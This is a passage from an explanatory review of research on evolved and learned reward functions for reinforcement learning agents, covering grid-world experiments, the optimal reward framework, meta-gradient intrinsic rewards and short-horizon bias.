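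The weights started close to zero. After ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in all five runs and mostly above 4. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which works like fatigue and saves energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, so agents were rewarded for an activity that drained their energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this helps newborns, which are rewarded for moving before they have found food, though it may hinder them once they know how to forage. If so, it resembles the liking for trees in Ackley and Littman's world, which protected the young and harmed the old. A reward function that changed with age could avoid the problem.

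The evolved weights depended on how hard it was to eat:

- In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents ate much more. The food weight rarely became large, and the movement weight showed no clear trend.
- When food always appeared near the centre, almost nothing evolved. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that an agent's birthplace mattered more there than what it had learned.
- When the food patch moved from corner to corner, finding food was about as hard as in the original arena, but the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

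Kanagawa and Doya then added a poisonous food that drained about half a unit of energy and had its own weight in the reward function. In most runs that weight became positive, so the agents had an innate liking for poison. They liked normal food more, and the population survived. The food supply helps to explain why, since the arena held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, and an agent that ate everything it met would still gain about 0.6 units per item. The weight for a poor but harmless food, worth 0.2 units, also varied between negative and positive. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection strongly constrained the most important reward and let the lesser ones vary. There were too few runs to tell whether selection favoured the taste for poison or merely failed to remove it.

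### A reward computed from kinship

To save computation, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, drop the outer loop and calculate a reward directly from what evolution favours, the survival and copying of genes. At each step, a living agent i receives

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(gᵢ, gⱼ),

where the sum runs over all agents j alive at the next step, including i itself, and k is the fraction of genes that two agents have in common. Suppose an agent has one living relative with 16 of its 32 genes, and everyone else is unrelated. Its reward is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step.

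When an agent dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of the kinship terms for all later steps. If one relative with a kinship term of 0.5 lived on indefinitely and the discount factor γ were 0.9, the final reward would be 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The program must assign this reward before the later steps happen, so it estimates the sum from the value functions of the surviving relatives. The researchers call their learning algorithm Evolutionary Value-Decomposition Networks (E-VDN).

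They tested it on a 50 by 50 grid where agents gather food, attack their neighbours and produce exact copies of themselves. Five founders each carried a different gene, so any two agents were either full kin or unrelated. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Violence within families rose as they began to breed, then fell once they learned to spare their relatives. Later, old agents let younger relatives kill and eat them. Agents are fertile only until age 40 and die by 50, and living those last ten steps takes ten units of food, as much as a newborn receives. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at this stage, the family ended up smaller, so the cannibalism had helped spread the family's gene.

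Abrantes and colleagues compared E-VDN with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that searches directly for a policy's weights. Both methods trained the same small network on 20 processors. E-VDN produced larger populations, longer lives and more births. When two families from each method shared a world over 90 test episodes, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. But CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where opponents keep changing. The test also compares a kinship reward with evolved policies, so it doesn't show whether that reward would beat an evolved reward.

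To match reward to fitness, the program needs the exact genes of every living agent at every step, including the steps after an agent's death. No animal has this information, and the researchers accept that such a reward can exist only inside a simulation. They claim that pursuing it leads toward fitness, not that it is the optimal reward function.

Genes in these worlds serve mainly as labels and do not encode behaviour, so counting them measures the success of a behaviour only if agents pass on both together. The discount factor also gives distant descendants almost no weight. With γ at 0.9, a copy alive 50 steps after an agent's death adds about 0.005 to the agent's final reward, so a family that thrives briefly and then collapses can still score well.

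To speed up some of the training, the researchers replaced the count of living relatives with the amount of food those relatives collected. They report that the two measures are almost equivalent in these simple worlds. Food is still a proxy, though, and in a world like that of Griffioen and colleagues, families could collect plenty of it and stop breeding.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) adds other agents' rewards to an agent's own in proportion to their genetic similarity. If helping lowers the helper's own reward by c and raises the other agent's by b, the helper's total changes by hb − c, where h is the similarity. Helping therefore raises the helper's total when hb is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule, the standard condition in biology for help between relatives to evolve. For two agents that share three genes out of four, b has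 to be more than a third larger than c.

### When selection corrected a bad drive

Some of Batali and Grundy's results look like shielding, in which good instincts protect bad motives from selection. When agents could inherit good behaviour as well as motives, the accuracy of the motives barely rose above zero in two of the three worlds among agents that learned by predicting scores. Batali and Grundy repeated some runs with agents that inherited motives but began life with random behaviour. Fitness fell, but the agents that learned by predicting scores evolved more accurate motives. Kanagawa and Doya's newborns also had no instincts, which may be why their liking for food evolved so reliably.

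A harmful drive can also persist because it leads agents to something useful. In a follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) scattered pitfalls among the agents. Each collision with a pitfall took 10 units of energy, and agents needed about 10 to 20 to stay alive. In all five runs where the population survived, the agents evolved an innate attraction to pitfalls. Food had built up around the pitfalls, and some agents survived three or four collisions, so the food they reached could make up for the energy they lost.

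The prey's evolved responses to predators were more sensible. In three of five runs, most prey evolved a dislike of seeing predators. In the other two, most prey liked seeing them, but they also strongly liked seeing one another, and living in groups may have protected them. The correction could be slow. In one run, the prey split into a fearful lineage and a sociable one at about five million steps, but the fearful lineage did not outnumber the sociable one until after eight million, roughly 150 generations later.

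Selection had the most difficulty correcting drives whose harm was shared by the whole population. When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators larger mouths, which made hunting easier, the food weight became negative on average, and they suggest that this restraint kept the prey from running out. The evidence for this is weak, since the one surviving population with a clear liking for food grew the most. But in a sixth run, predators with a strong liking for both food and the sight of prey multiplied until the prey collapsed, and then died out. Much as with the creatures that Ackley edited to use more of their food, what helped each predator feed harmed the population. The predators' liking for food was still high just before they died out, so selection had not corrected it in time.

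## The search for an optimal reward function

Kanagawa and Doya could see which drives evolved, but they had no separate measure of which would have served their agents best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed such a measure in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They listed thousands of reward functions, let the same kind of agent learn under each, and counted how much it ate. Mutation, mating and population size don't affect this test, so if the best reward function differs from fitness, the reason is easier to trace to the agent and its world.

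### The definition

The optimal reward function is the candidate that gives the highest average fitness:

r_opt = argmax over r in R of E_w [ E_h [ F(h) ] ]

- A candidate reward function is r, and R is the set of all candidates.
- A world is w. E_w averages over the worlds that the agent might be born into, weighted by how likely each one is.
- A history is h, the full record of what one agent observes and does in world w while it learns from r. Chance affects every lifetime, so E_h averages over many of them.
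- F(h) is the fitness of that history, such as the number of meals in it.
- "Argmax" picks the r for which the average is highest.

The agent's learning method, senses and settings have no symbols here, but they affect every history h.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. Under one reward function, the agent eats 30 meals in the first world and 10 in the second, and under another it eats 18 in both. The averages are 20 and 18, so the first reward function is optimal, even though an agent born in the second world would eat 8 more meals with the other.

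One obvious candidate is fitness itself. If fitness is the number of meals, a reward of +1 for each meal adds up to the agent's lifetime fitness. As long as R includes this reward, the optimal reward does at least as well on average, because it is the reward in R with the highest average fitness. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, adds that this holds even if the agent discounts later rewards and the fitness measure does not.

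The guarantee holds only on average, so it does not apply to every single agent. It also applies only to the true optimum, which a real search may miss. A program that scores each candidate reward on a few lifetimes can pick one that was merely lucky, and that reward may then do worse than using fitness itself as the reward. The experiments therefore have to show whether another reward beats fitness, and by how much.

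### Food, water and thirst

The first two experiments use a 6 by 6 grid, which walls with gaps divide into four rooms. The agents use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward to come if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, b ranges over the actions available there, γ is the discount factor (0.99) and α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes takes a random one.

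In the 2009 experiment, food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between worlds. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and a meal removes hunger for only one step. Drinking does not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Each agent lives for 75,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so drinking raised a hungry, thirsty agent's reward by 0.04. An agent rewarded only for food could also learn to drink, but it would have to connect a meal to an earlier drink on the other side of the grid. With a penalty for thirst, the agent's reward rises as soon as it drinks.

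Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, and 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate less because avoiding thirst was so rewarding.

### The boxes experiment

In the other experiment on this grid, the food is in two boxes, which stand in two of the four corners. This makes six possible worlds. Feeding works as follows:

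1. A closed box always contains food.
2. If the agent opens the box, it is half-open for one step.
3. If the agent eats during that step, its fitness rises by one. Otherwise, the food escapes.
4. The box is then open and empty. At each step it closes with a probability of 0.1, and once closed it contains food again.

The agent senses its position, its hunger, the state of both boxes and whether there is food where it stands. Each reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of the agent's position. The researchers tested 54,000 of these functions.

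They ran the search under two conditions. In the "constant" condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the "step" condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. Agents could not gain fitness in that first half, but they could learn where the boxes were and how to open them.

Singh and colleagues compared the best reward function with the best fitness-based one, which may use only two numbers, one for having just eaten and one for everything else.

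| Agent | Boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten | Both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten | One open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
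| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, so the reward for a half-open box is in effect a reward for opening one. In the constant condition, the best reward function gives 0.1 or 0.2 for this and a negative reward in every other situation where the agent is hungry. In the step condition, opening a box brings a reward of −0.01, but a hungry agent gets −0.05 the rest of the time, so it still learns to open boxes.

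This helped in the step condition. Agents with the best reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and they ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the fitness-based reward had received −0.01 at every step whatever they did, so they still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

The best reward function also gives a larger reward for eating when the other box is open. Agents that learned from it ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. A box takes ten steps to close on average, longer than the average trip between boxes, so running between them works better than waiting. The researchers chose the closing probability to make this true. Their experiment therefore shows that a search can find an indirect reward where one is useful, but not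 how often such environments occur.

Even the small negative numbers in the fitness-based columns are useful, because they encourage exploration. The values in the agent's table start near zero. If hunger brings a slightly negative reward, the value of each action the agent tries soon falls below zero, so the agent switches to actions it has not tried. Agents that got a positive reward for eating and exactly zero for hunger lacked this incentive and did much worse, although both rewards favour the same behaviour in the long run.

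Some of the 54,000 reward functions made agents keep both boxes open more often than the best one did. These agents opened boxes without taking the time to eat, and their fitness suffered. Skipping the meal saves a step on the way to the next box, so a good learner will skip it if the reward for opening is high enough relative to the reward for eating. Those reward functions were misspecified, and more learning would only have made their agents better at opening boxes. The search rejected them because it scored agents by how many meals they ate. A designer who noticed that opening boxes is useful and added a reward for it by hand might not have had that check.

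In their well-known textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what an agent should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand. They argue that an extensive search can safely break the rule because it tests each reward function against the final goal.

The exact numbers in the table are less reliable than the overall pattern. The researchers tested only a coarse set of values, which they chose after some experience with these worlds, and the highest of the 54,000 noisy scores is probably so high partly because of luck.

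### A reward for doing something new

In another experiment in the 2010 paper, the reward depends on the agent's own history. The world is a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It plans its route with a model learned from experience, but the model uses only what the agent currently senses, so it leaves out where the agent has already looked.

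The reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

reward = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took one step ago gives 1 − 1/1 = 0 in the second part, and one it last took ten steps ago gives 0.9. With β_c at zero, the reward is simply fitness.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
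|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating caught about one worm in its life. Its model predicted more food where it had already found some, so it kept going back there, but a new worm never appears where the agent has just eaten. Random movement did more than 50 times better because it took the agent into other corridors.

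The best reward function gives the agent a reason to move on without correcting its faulty model. Its weight for novelty is almost seven times its weight for food. An action last taken ten steps ago earns about 0.89 from novelty, while a worm adds only 0.147. Although this agent is rewarded mainly for variety, it eats hundreds of times more worms than an agent rewarded only for eating them. The small weight on food still matters, because without it the agent would eat worms only for novelty.

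### Why an agent's limits matter

Suppose an agent could find the behaviour with the highest possible fitness in any world. Rewarding it for fitness would produce that behaviour, and no other reward could lead to higher fitness. So fitness is an optimal reward for an agent without limits, and any advantage of another reward must come from the agent's limits.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people in 2006. According to Singh and colleagues, the two argued that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best if their only goal were to have as many descendants as possible. Anyone who understands less benefits from also valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

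In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this by giving agents specific limits and searching for rewards that compensated for them. They write from a designer's point of view, so their "objective reward" takes the place of fitness.

Their first test varied how far ahead an agent could plan. They used the corridor world again, but now the agent could always see the worm and never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead. An agent that looks only three steps ahead cannot tell which actions lead to a distant worm, so with fitness as its reward it moves at random until the worm is close. Rewarding it for actions it has not taken recently makes it search the grid more systematically.

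Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero, the agent does not plan and moves at random, so the reward makes no difference. At depths of eight and above, fitness worked as well as any other reward. At the depths in between, the best reward improved performance, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning would. They expect the same pattern with other kinds of limits, with the benefit greatest for agents of middling ability and disappearing as the limit is lifted.

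In their other corridor experiments, the agent was limited in what it remembered or how it modelled the world. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps, averaged over runs of 200,000 steps.

| Limit | What the agent did when rewarded for fitness | Fitness reward | Best reward found | Agent used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot remember where it has looked | Returned to the same place | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
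| Cannot tell two dark squares apart | Went into a dark room and came out on the same side | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Ignores how the wind depends on the worm's position | Tried to push past a fan | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The last column shows a benchmark agent for each world. The first row repeats the hidden-worm world with longer lives, and its benchmark is an agent that keeps track of where the worm could be. In the other two rows, the benchmark is the best agent that walks around the trouble spot. In the first row, the agent with the fitness reward ate 0.009 worms per 1,000 steps, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. The best reward brought an agent that doesn't keep track of the worm to about 65% of the benchmark.

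For the dark room and the fan, the useful reward penalized the agent for being in places where its predictions kept failing and gave it a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. Without the bonus, a newborn agent would avoid the whole world, because it predicts badly everywhere. The result resembles anxiety about confusing places. It keeps the agent on a longer route that it understands, which is a good solution only while the agent can't learn the shorter one.

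These rewards differ from those used in reward shaping, an older technique in which a designer adds hints to speed up learning. Sorg describes a hint that went wrong: a simulated bicycle got a small bonus for riding toward its goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of hint that avoids this problem. If Φ is any function that scores situations, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. With this kind of hint, the bicycle would lose roughly as much reward for riding away from its goal as it had gained for riding toward it.

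That safeguard also limits what shaping can do. For many learners, such hints are equivalent to different starting values in the table, which experience eventually overwrites. This is fine if the agent only needs to learn faster, but the forgetful agent would go back to waiting in the wrong corridor once the hints were overwritten. To change its behaviour permanently, its reward has to give it a different goal from the designer's.

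### Adjusting the reward during one lifetime

Testing tens of thousands of reward functions is possible only in very small worlds. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, describe a cheaper method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design, that improves the reward function while a single agent lives. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent plans a few steps ahead with its current reward function, which gives each action a score.
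2. It chooses an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.
3. It observes how much fitness the step brought.
4. It calculates how a small change in each number in the reward function would have affected the probability of its recent actions. It then shifts the numbers so that actions followed by high fitness become more likely.

The fourth step works because planning turns a reward function into behaviour by a calculation that has a slope almost everywhere. The researchers prove that the numbers settle under certain conditions, typically at a reward function that no small change would improve, though a much better one may exist.

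They tested the method in a corridor world where food was never more than six steps away. Agents that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from adjusting their rewards, but those that planned fewer steps ahead did clearly better than similar agents with a fixed reward for eating. When the reward function had a separate number for every pair of observation and action, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible result. They did so even with a false map that left out the walls between the corridors, although learning then took more than ten times as long.

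However, a reward function with that many numbers can specify how the agent should act as well as what it should achieve. The researchers prove that such a table can produce any policy, whatever model the agent plans with. The search can therefore store "turn left here" in the reward function, which may then lose the main advantage of rewards over policies, that they remain useful when the route changes. The simpler reward based on recent actions can't do this. Learning was faster with this reward at planning depths of three to five, but it fell short of the best result at lower depths.

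This method changes the reward function during life, so it does not produce innate values in the sense used here. It also requires measuring fitness at every step, which is easy when fitness is the number of worms eaten but impossible when it is the number of surviving grandchildren. Later researchers extended the approach to deep neural networks, in part because the exhaustive search used in the first papers does not scale, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes.

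### Optimal for one agent, one lifetime and one set of worlds

The main weakness of the framework is that a reward function is optimal only for the conditions of the search. Sorg shows how much this can matter with a 6 by 6 grid world that has worms in one corner and fish in another. An agent can eat the worms, which are worth 0.04 each, or use them as bait for fish, which are worth 1.0. Eating worms is easy, because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To catch a fish, it has to pick up a worm and carry it past the walls without eating it, and it needs a new worm for each fish.

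Sorg searched for the best reward function for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, using the same Q-learning agent each time.

| Length of life (steps) | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

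In the middle range of lifetimes, an agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards to make up for the effort. The best reward function therefore makes fish unpleasant, although fish are by far the most valuable food in this world. Above 26,000 steps, learning to fish is worthwhile, and the best reward function makes worms unpleasant so that the agent doesn't eat its bait. With rewards that kept the true order of worms and fish, agents did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. At that length and beyond, the best reward was worth about 450 more fish, or the equivalent in worms.

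Suppose an agent lives for 50,000 steps with the reward function that was best for a life of 25,000. It does as well as any agent in the search up to step 25,000, then falls further behind with every step, because it keeps eating worms at 0.04 each while an agent with the other reward function catches fish. Its dislike of fish has become misspecified only because the agent lives longer. Further learning won't correct this, since the agent finds every fish it tries unpleasant.

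The lifetime at which a different reward function becomes best also depends on the agent's own settings. The more often an agent acts at random, the longer it has to live before fishing is worthwhile, because a random action can make it eat the worm it is carrying. An agent that wasted fewer worms would need the reward function that favors fish at a shorter lifetime. Improving a learner can therefore make its reward function wrong, even if it was previously the best one available.

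The set of worlds matters in a similar way, which is why Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that any single principle could account for all intrinsic motivation. In every world of the boxes experiment, the food was in boxes, so a liking for opening them was always useful. If the food had moved to the open floor, agents would still have found opening boxes rewarding. In the step condition, they opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps, which was useful only because food came later. If food had never come, they would have behaved the same way during those steps, and the effort would have been wasted.

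Some optimal rewards work outside the world in which a search found them. Sorg and colleagues swapped the best reward functions for the dark room and the windy world with the fan. In the dark room, the windy world's reward function yielded 89.6 worms per 1,000 steps, as good as the dark room's own. In the windy world, the dark room's reward function yielded 78.2, compared with 80.6 for the windy world's own. Both swapped functions did far better than rewarding fitness. In both worlds, the agent's difficulty was a place it could not model, and the reward responded to bad predictions rather than to darkness or wind. Two small grids with the same agent are limited evidence, but they suggest that a reward transfers better when it depends on the agent's own weakness than on particular objects.

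The experiments on planning depth did not include a similar swap. The researchers searched for a new reward function at each depth, so their results show that a far-sighted agent does not need a special reward, but not what would happen if an agent kept the reward function it had as a poor planner and then became a good one. In the corridor world, such an agent would see the worm and know the way to it, but it would still strongly prefer actions it had not taken recently and might well take the long way round.

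## Learning a reward function by gradient descent

Trying out reward functions one at a time works when each is a short list of numbers, but a neural network that scores video game images can have more than a million weights. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, each by a small step in the direction that improves the agent's performance. Sorg and colleagues used it to learn reward functions for agents that plan with a fixed procedure. For an agent that learns, the program has to calculate the slope through the agent's own updates, and the result is called the meta-gradient.

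### The meta-gradient for one policy update

Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy and η for those of the reward function. F(θ) is the average fitness of a policy with parameters θ, and J(θ, η) is the average reward that this policy collects from the reward function. One round of training has four steps:

1. The agent updates its policy to get more reward: θ′ = θ + α ∂J/∂θ, where α is its learning rate.
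2. The program measures the fitness of the new policy, F(θ′).
3. The program calculates how that fitness depends on η. The reward parameters change the update, the update changes the policy, and the policy changes the fitness. By the chain rule, dF/dη = dF/dθ′ × dθ′/dη. The old θ counts as fixed, so dθ′/dη = α ∂²J/∂η∂θ.
4. The program changes the reward function: η ← η + β dF/dη, where β is a step size.

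As an invented example, suppose a newborn animal sits beside a log and can dig or wait. Digging brings one grub, waiting brings none, and fitness is the number of grubs. The animal digs with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The reward function gives η for digging and 0 for waiting. η starts at −0.4, which is a bad value because it makes the animal dislike digging. Let α be 1 and β be 4.

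1. The average reward is pη, and its slope with respect to θ is ηp(1 − p) = −0.4 × 0.25 = −0.1. The animal's θ falls to −0.1, and its probability of digging falls to 0.475.
2. Its fitness is now 0.475 grubs per attempt. The slope of fitness with respect to θ′ is 0.475 × 0.525 = 0.249.
3. The slope of θ′ with respect to η is αp(1 − p) = 0.25. The meta-gradient is 0.249 × 0.25 = 0.062.
4. The reward for digging rises by 4 × 0.062, from −0.4 to about −0.15.

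Repeating the calculation with another newborn raises η to about +0.10, and from then on newborns learn to dig. The program finds which way to change η without testing a second reward function.

In this example, a larger η always helps, so the reward for digging would grow without limit. Real systems usually cap the output. The calculation also includes only the fitness that the program measures right after the update, so η would still rise if the grubs made the animal ill ten updates later.

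### A reward trained alongside one agent

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) was the first paper to apply this calculation to learning agents that see a game's screen. The agent trains on the sum of the game's own score and a learned reward, while the program adjusts the learned reward to raise only the game score. Step 2 normally requires playing a new episode with the new policy. To save data, the program reuses the old episode and gives more weight to actions that the new policy makes more likely.

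On 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps each, agents with the learned reward beat otherwise identical agents on every game, and by more than 10% on nine of them. They also beat agents that got a constant bonus for staying alive, except on Space Invaders and Asterix. However, some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward on each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings.

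Their experiments with simulated walking bodies avoid this problem because they did not tune the settings for each body. They also made the task harder by giving its reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped on four of the five bodies and hurt on the four-legged Ant. When agents trained on the learned reward alone, they did about as well on three bodies, worse on one and better on one. The learned reward therefore contained enough information about the task to replace the original.

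As with Sorg and colleagues' method, the rewards kept changing during the agent's only life, so they were not innate values. The reward that suited the trained agent at the end might be of little use to a newborn one.

### Rewards trained across many lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward function that newborn agents could use. The method works like this:

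1. The program draws a task and gives an agent a random policy.
2. The agent acts and updates its policy five times, using only the learned reward.
3. The program calculates how the reward parameters affected those updates, and shifts them so that agents collect more of the task's own reward over their lives.
4. The agent carries on from there until its life ends, and then the program starts again with a new task and a new agent.

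The program ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the reward parameters 200,000 times. For testing, the researchers froze the parameters and let new agents learn from scratch.

The reward function is a recurrent network with a memory, and it takes in everything that has happened since the agent's birth, including situations, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes. Its parameters stay fixed during a test life, but the same step can bring different rewards at different ages. An agent can therefore have an innate liking for places it has not yet visited.

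The researchers tested the method in four small grid worlds. Three of these worlds contain objects or boxes called A, B and C, and the episode ends when the agent reaches or opens one.

| World | The task | Episodes in a life | What the learned reward favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal, which moves only between lives | 200 | Unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then the goal |
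| Random ABC | Each life has new values: A from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, C from 0 to 0.5 | 50 | Trying A and C, then returning to the better one |
| Key-Box | As in Random ABC, but the agent needs a key to open the boxes | 5,000 | Fetching the key and exploring the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap every 250 episodes; B is worth −0.5 | 1,000 | The better object, until shortly before a swap |

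In Empty Rooms, agents with two standard curiosity rewards wasted time by continuing to explore after they had found the goal. Agents with the learned reward stopped, because there had only ever been one goal in training. In Key-Box, agents that trained on the task's own reward never learned to open a box, while the learned reward led to nearly the best possible exploration. The learned reward carried knowledge from earlier lives, which the other agents lacked. These comparisons therefore show how valuable such knowledge can be, but not that the learned reward is a better curiosity reward in general.

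In the last world, the reward for going to the better object became negative a few episodes before A and C swapped values. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly after the swap. This was useful because the swaps always came on schedule. If they stopped, an agent with the same reward function would presumably still turn away from the best object every 250 episodes and lose reward for no benefit. Similarly, agents in Random ABC got negative rewards for approaching B throughout their lives. If B became the most valuable object, this innate aversion would be misspecified.

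### Changed actions and other learners

Zheng and colleagues also tested the reward function from Random ABC on agents that differed from those in training. In one test, they reversed the actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. In another, they added four diagonal moves. In a third, the agents learned by Q-learning, although the reward function had been trained with actor-critic agents, which adjust their policy directly. The learned reward helped the agents in all three tests. The researchers explain that it scores changes in the agent's situation, whatever action caused them.

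They compared this with two methods that transfer a policy. MAML finds starting parameters from which a policy can adapt to a new task after a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy that runs for the agent's whole life and adapts through its memory. With the original actions, both did well from the first episode because their agents could already move around. Agents with the learned reward overtook MAML, but caught up with RL² only at the end of their lives. With reversed actions, both policy methods did poorly. Neither can be used with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

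These results support the argument that rewards transfer better than policies when the route changes, but the experiments did not test a change of goal. The agents were still in the same small room, and A, B and C had the same ranges of values.

### The cost of looking only a few updates ahead

An exact meta-gradient would follow the effects of a reward through every later update in the agent's life. With thousands of updates, that takes too much memory and computation, so Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after five updates. Without a correction, a reward function trained this way would favour quick gains.

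Random ABC shows how this can go wrong. On average, A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25. An agent that always goes to C collects about 12.5 over its 50 episodes. An agent that tries A, then C, and then stays with the better one collects about 19, but it earns 0.25 less on average in the first episode. A program that evaluated the reward function on that episode alone would train it to steer agents away from A.

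Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem in programs that tune a neural network's learning rate, in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. On a simplified task with 1,000 dimensions and random noise, they compared the final loss (lower is better) from three ways of choosing the learning rate and momentum, a related setting.

| Settings | Loss after 250 steps |
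|---|---|
| Best for the whole run | 4.25 |
| Best fixed values | 42.19 |
| Best for the next step, at every step | 63.86 |

A small learning rate helps immediately because it damps the noise in the steepest directions. But it slows progress in the shallow directions, where most of the remaining improvement lies. Looking one step ahead was just as good as looking further when there was no noise or when every direction was equally steep.

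The bias was also large in a real network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues tuned one schedule to do well after 100 steps and another after 20,000. At 20,000 steps, the training loss from the short-term schedule was more than a thousand times higher than from the long-term one. They warn against relying on a weak search to hide the bias, since a better search would then produce a worse result. The same warning applies to any outer loop with the wrong measure of success.

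Their results concern learning rates, but a reward function also partly sets the learning rate. In a plain policy-gradient update like the one above, doubling every reward doubles the size of the step. A reward network that can output larger or smaller rewards at different ages can therefore speed up or slow down learning, and a short-sighted outer loop could make it do so at the wrong time.

Zheng and colleagues' answer is the lifetime value function. This is a second recurrent network, which estimates how much task reward the agent will still collect before its life ends. The program adds this estimate to the reward that it observes directly:

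lifetime return ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(history so far),

where r₁ to rₙ are task rewards and V is the lifetime value function. Once an agent has tried A and found it valuable, V rises, because the agent can return to A for the rest of its life. The program then counts the exploratory episode as a success even if it brought little reward.

To test whether the lifetime return mattered, the researchers replaced it with the return from a single episode. The learned rewards became less useful in the three worlds with A, B and C, where agents have to give up reward in one episode to do better later. Removing the reward network's memory made performance much worse in all the worlds.

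The lifetime value function solves only part of the problem. It adds later rewards to the score, but the meta-gradient still passes through only five updates. If a reward gradually made an agent's policy too rigid to change, and the harm appeared a hundred updates later, the program could trace little of that harm back to the reward. The discount factor is also 0.99 per step, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. Although a life in Key-Box can last up to 500,000 steps, the function mostly counts rewards from the next few hundred.

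Some theorists avoid cutting off the updates by assuming that the agent finishes learning. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) evaluates the outer objective at the best policy for a given reward function, regardless of how many updates an agent would need to find it. This removes the bias toward quick gains, but it also leaves out slow or incomplete learning, which is one of the main reasons to give an agent a reward other than fitness.

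### Training the reward network as an agent

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) does not use the meta-gradient. It treats the reward network as a second reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the rewards it gives the first agent. If a reward is followed by better performance later in the first agent's life, the network becomes more likely to give similar rewards in similar circumstances. The method needs no formula for how the first agent learns, and treats that agent's updates as part of an unpredictable environment.

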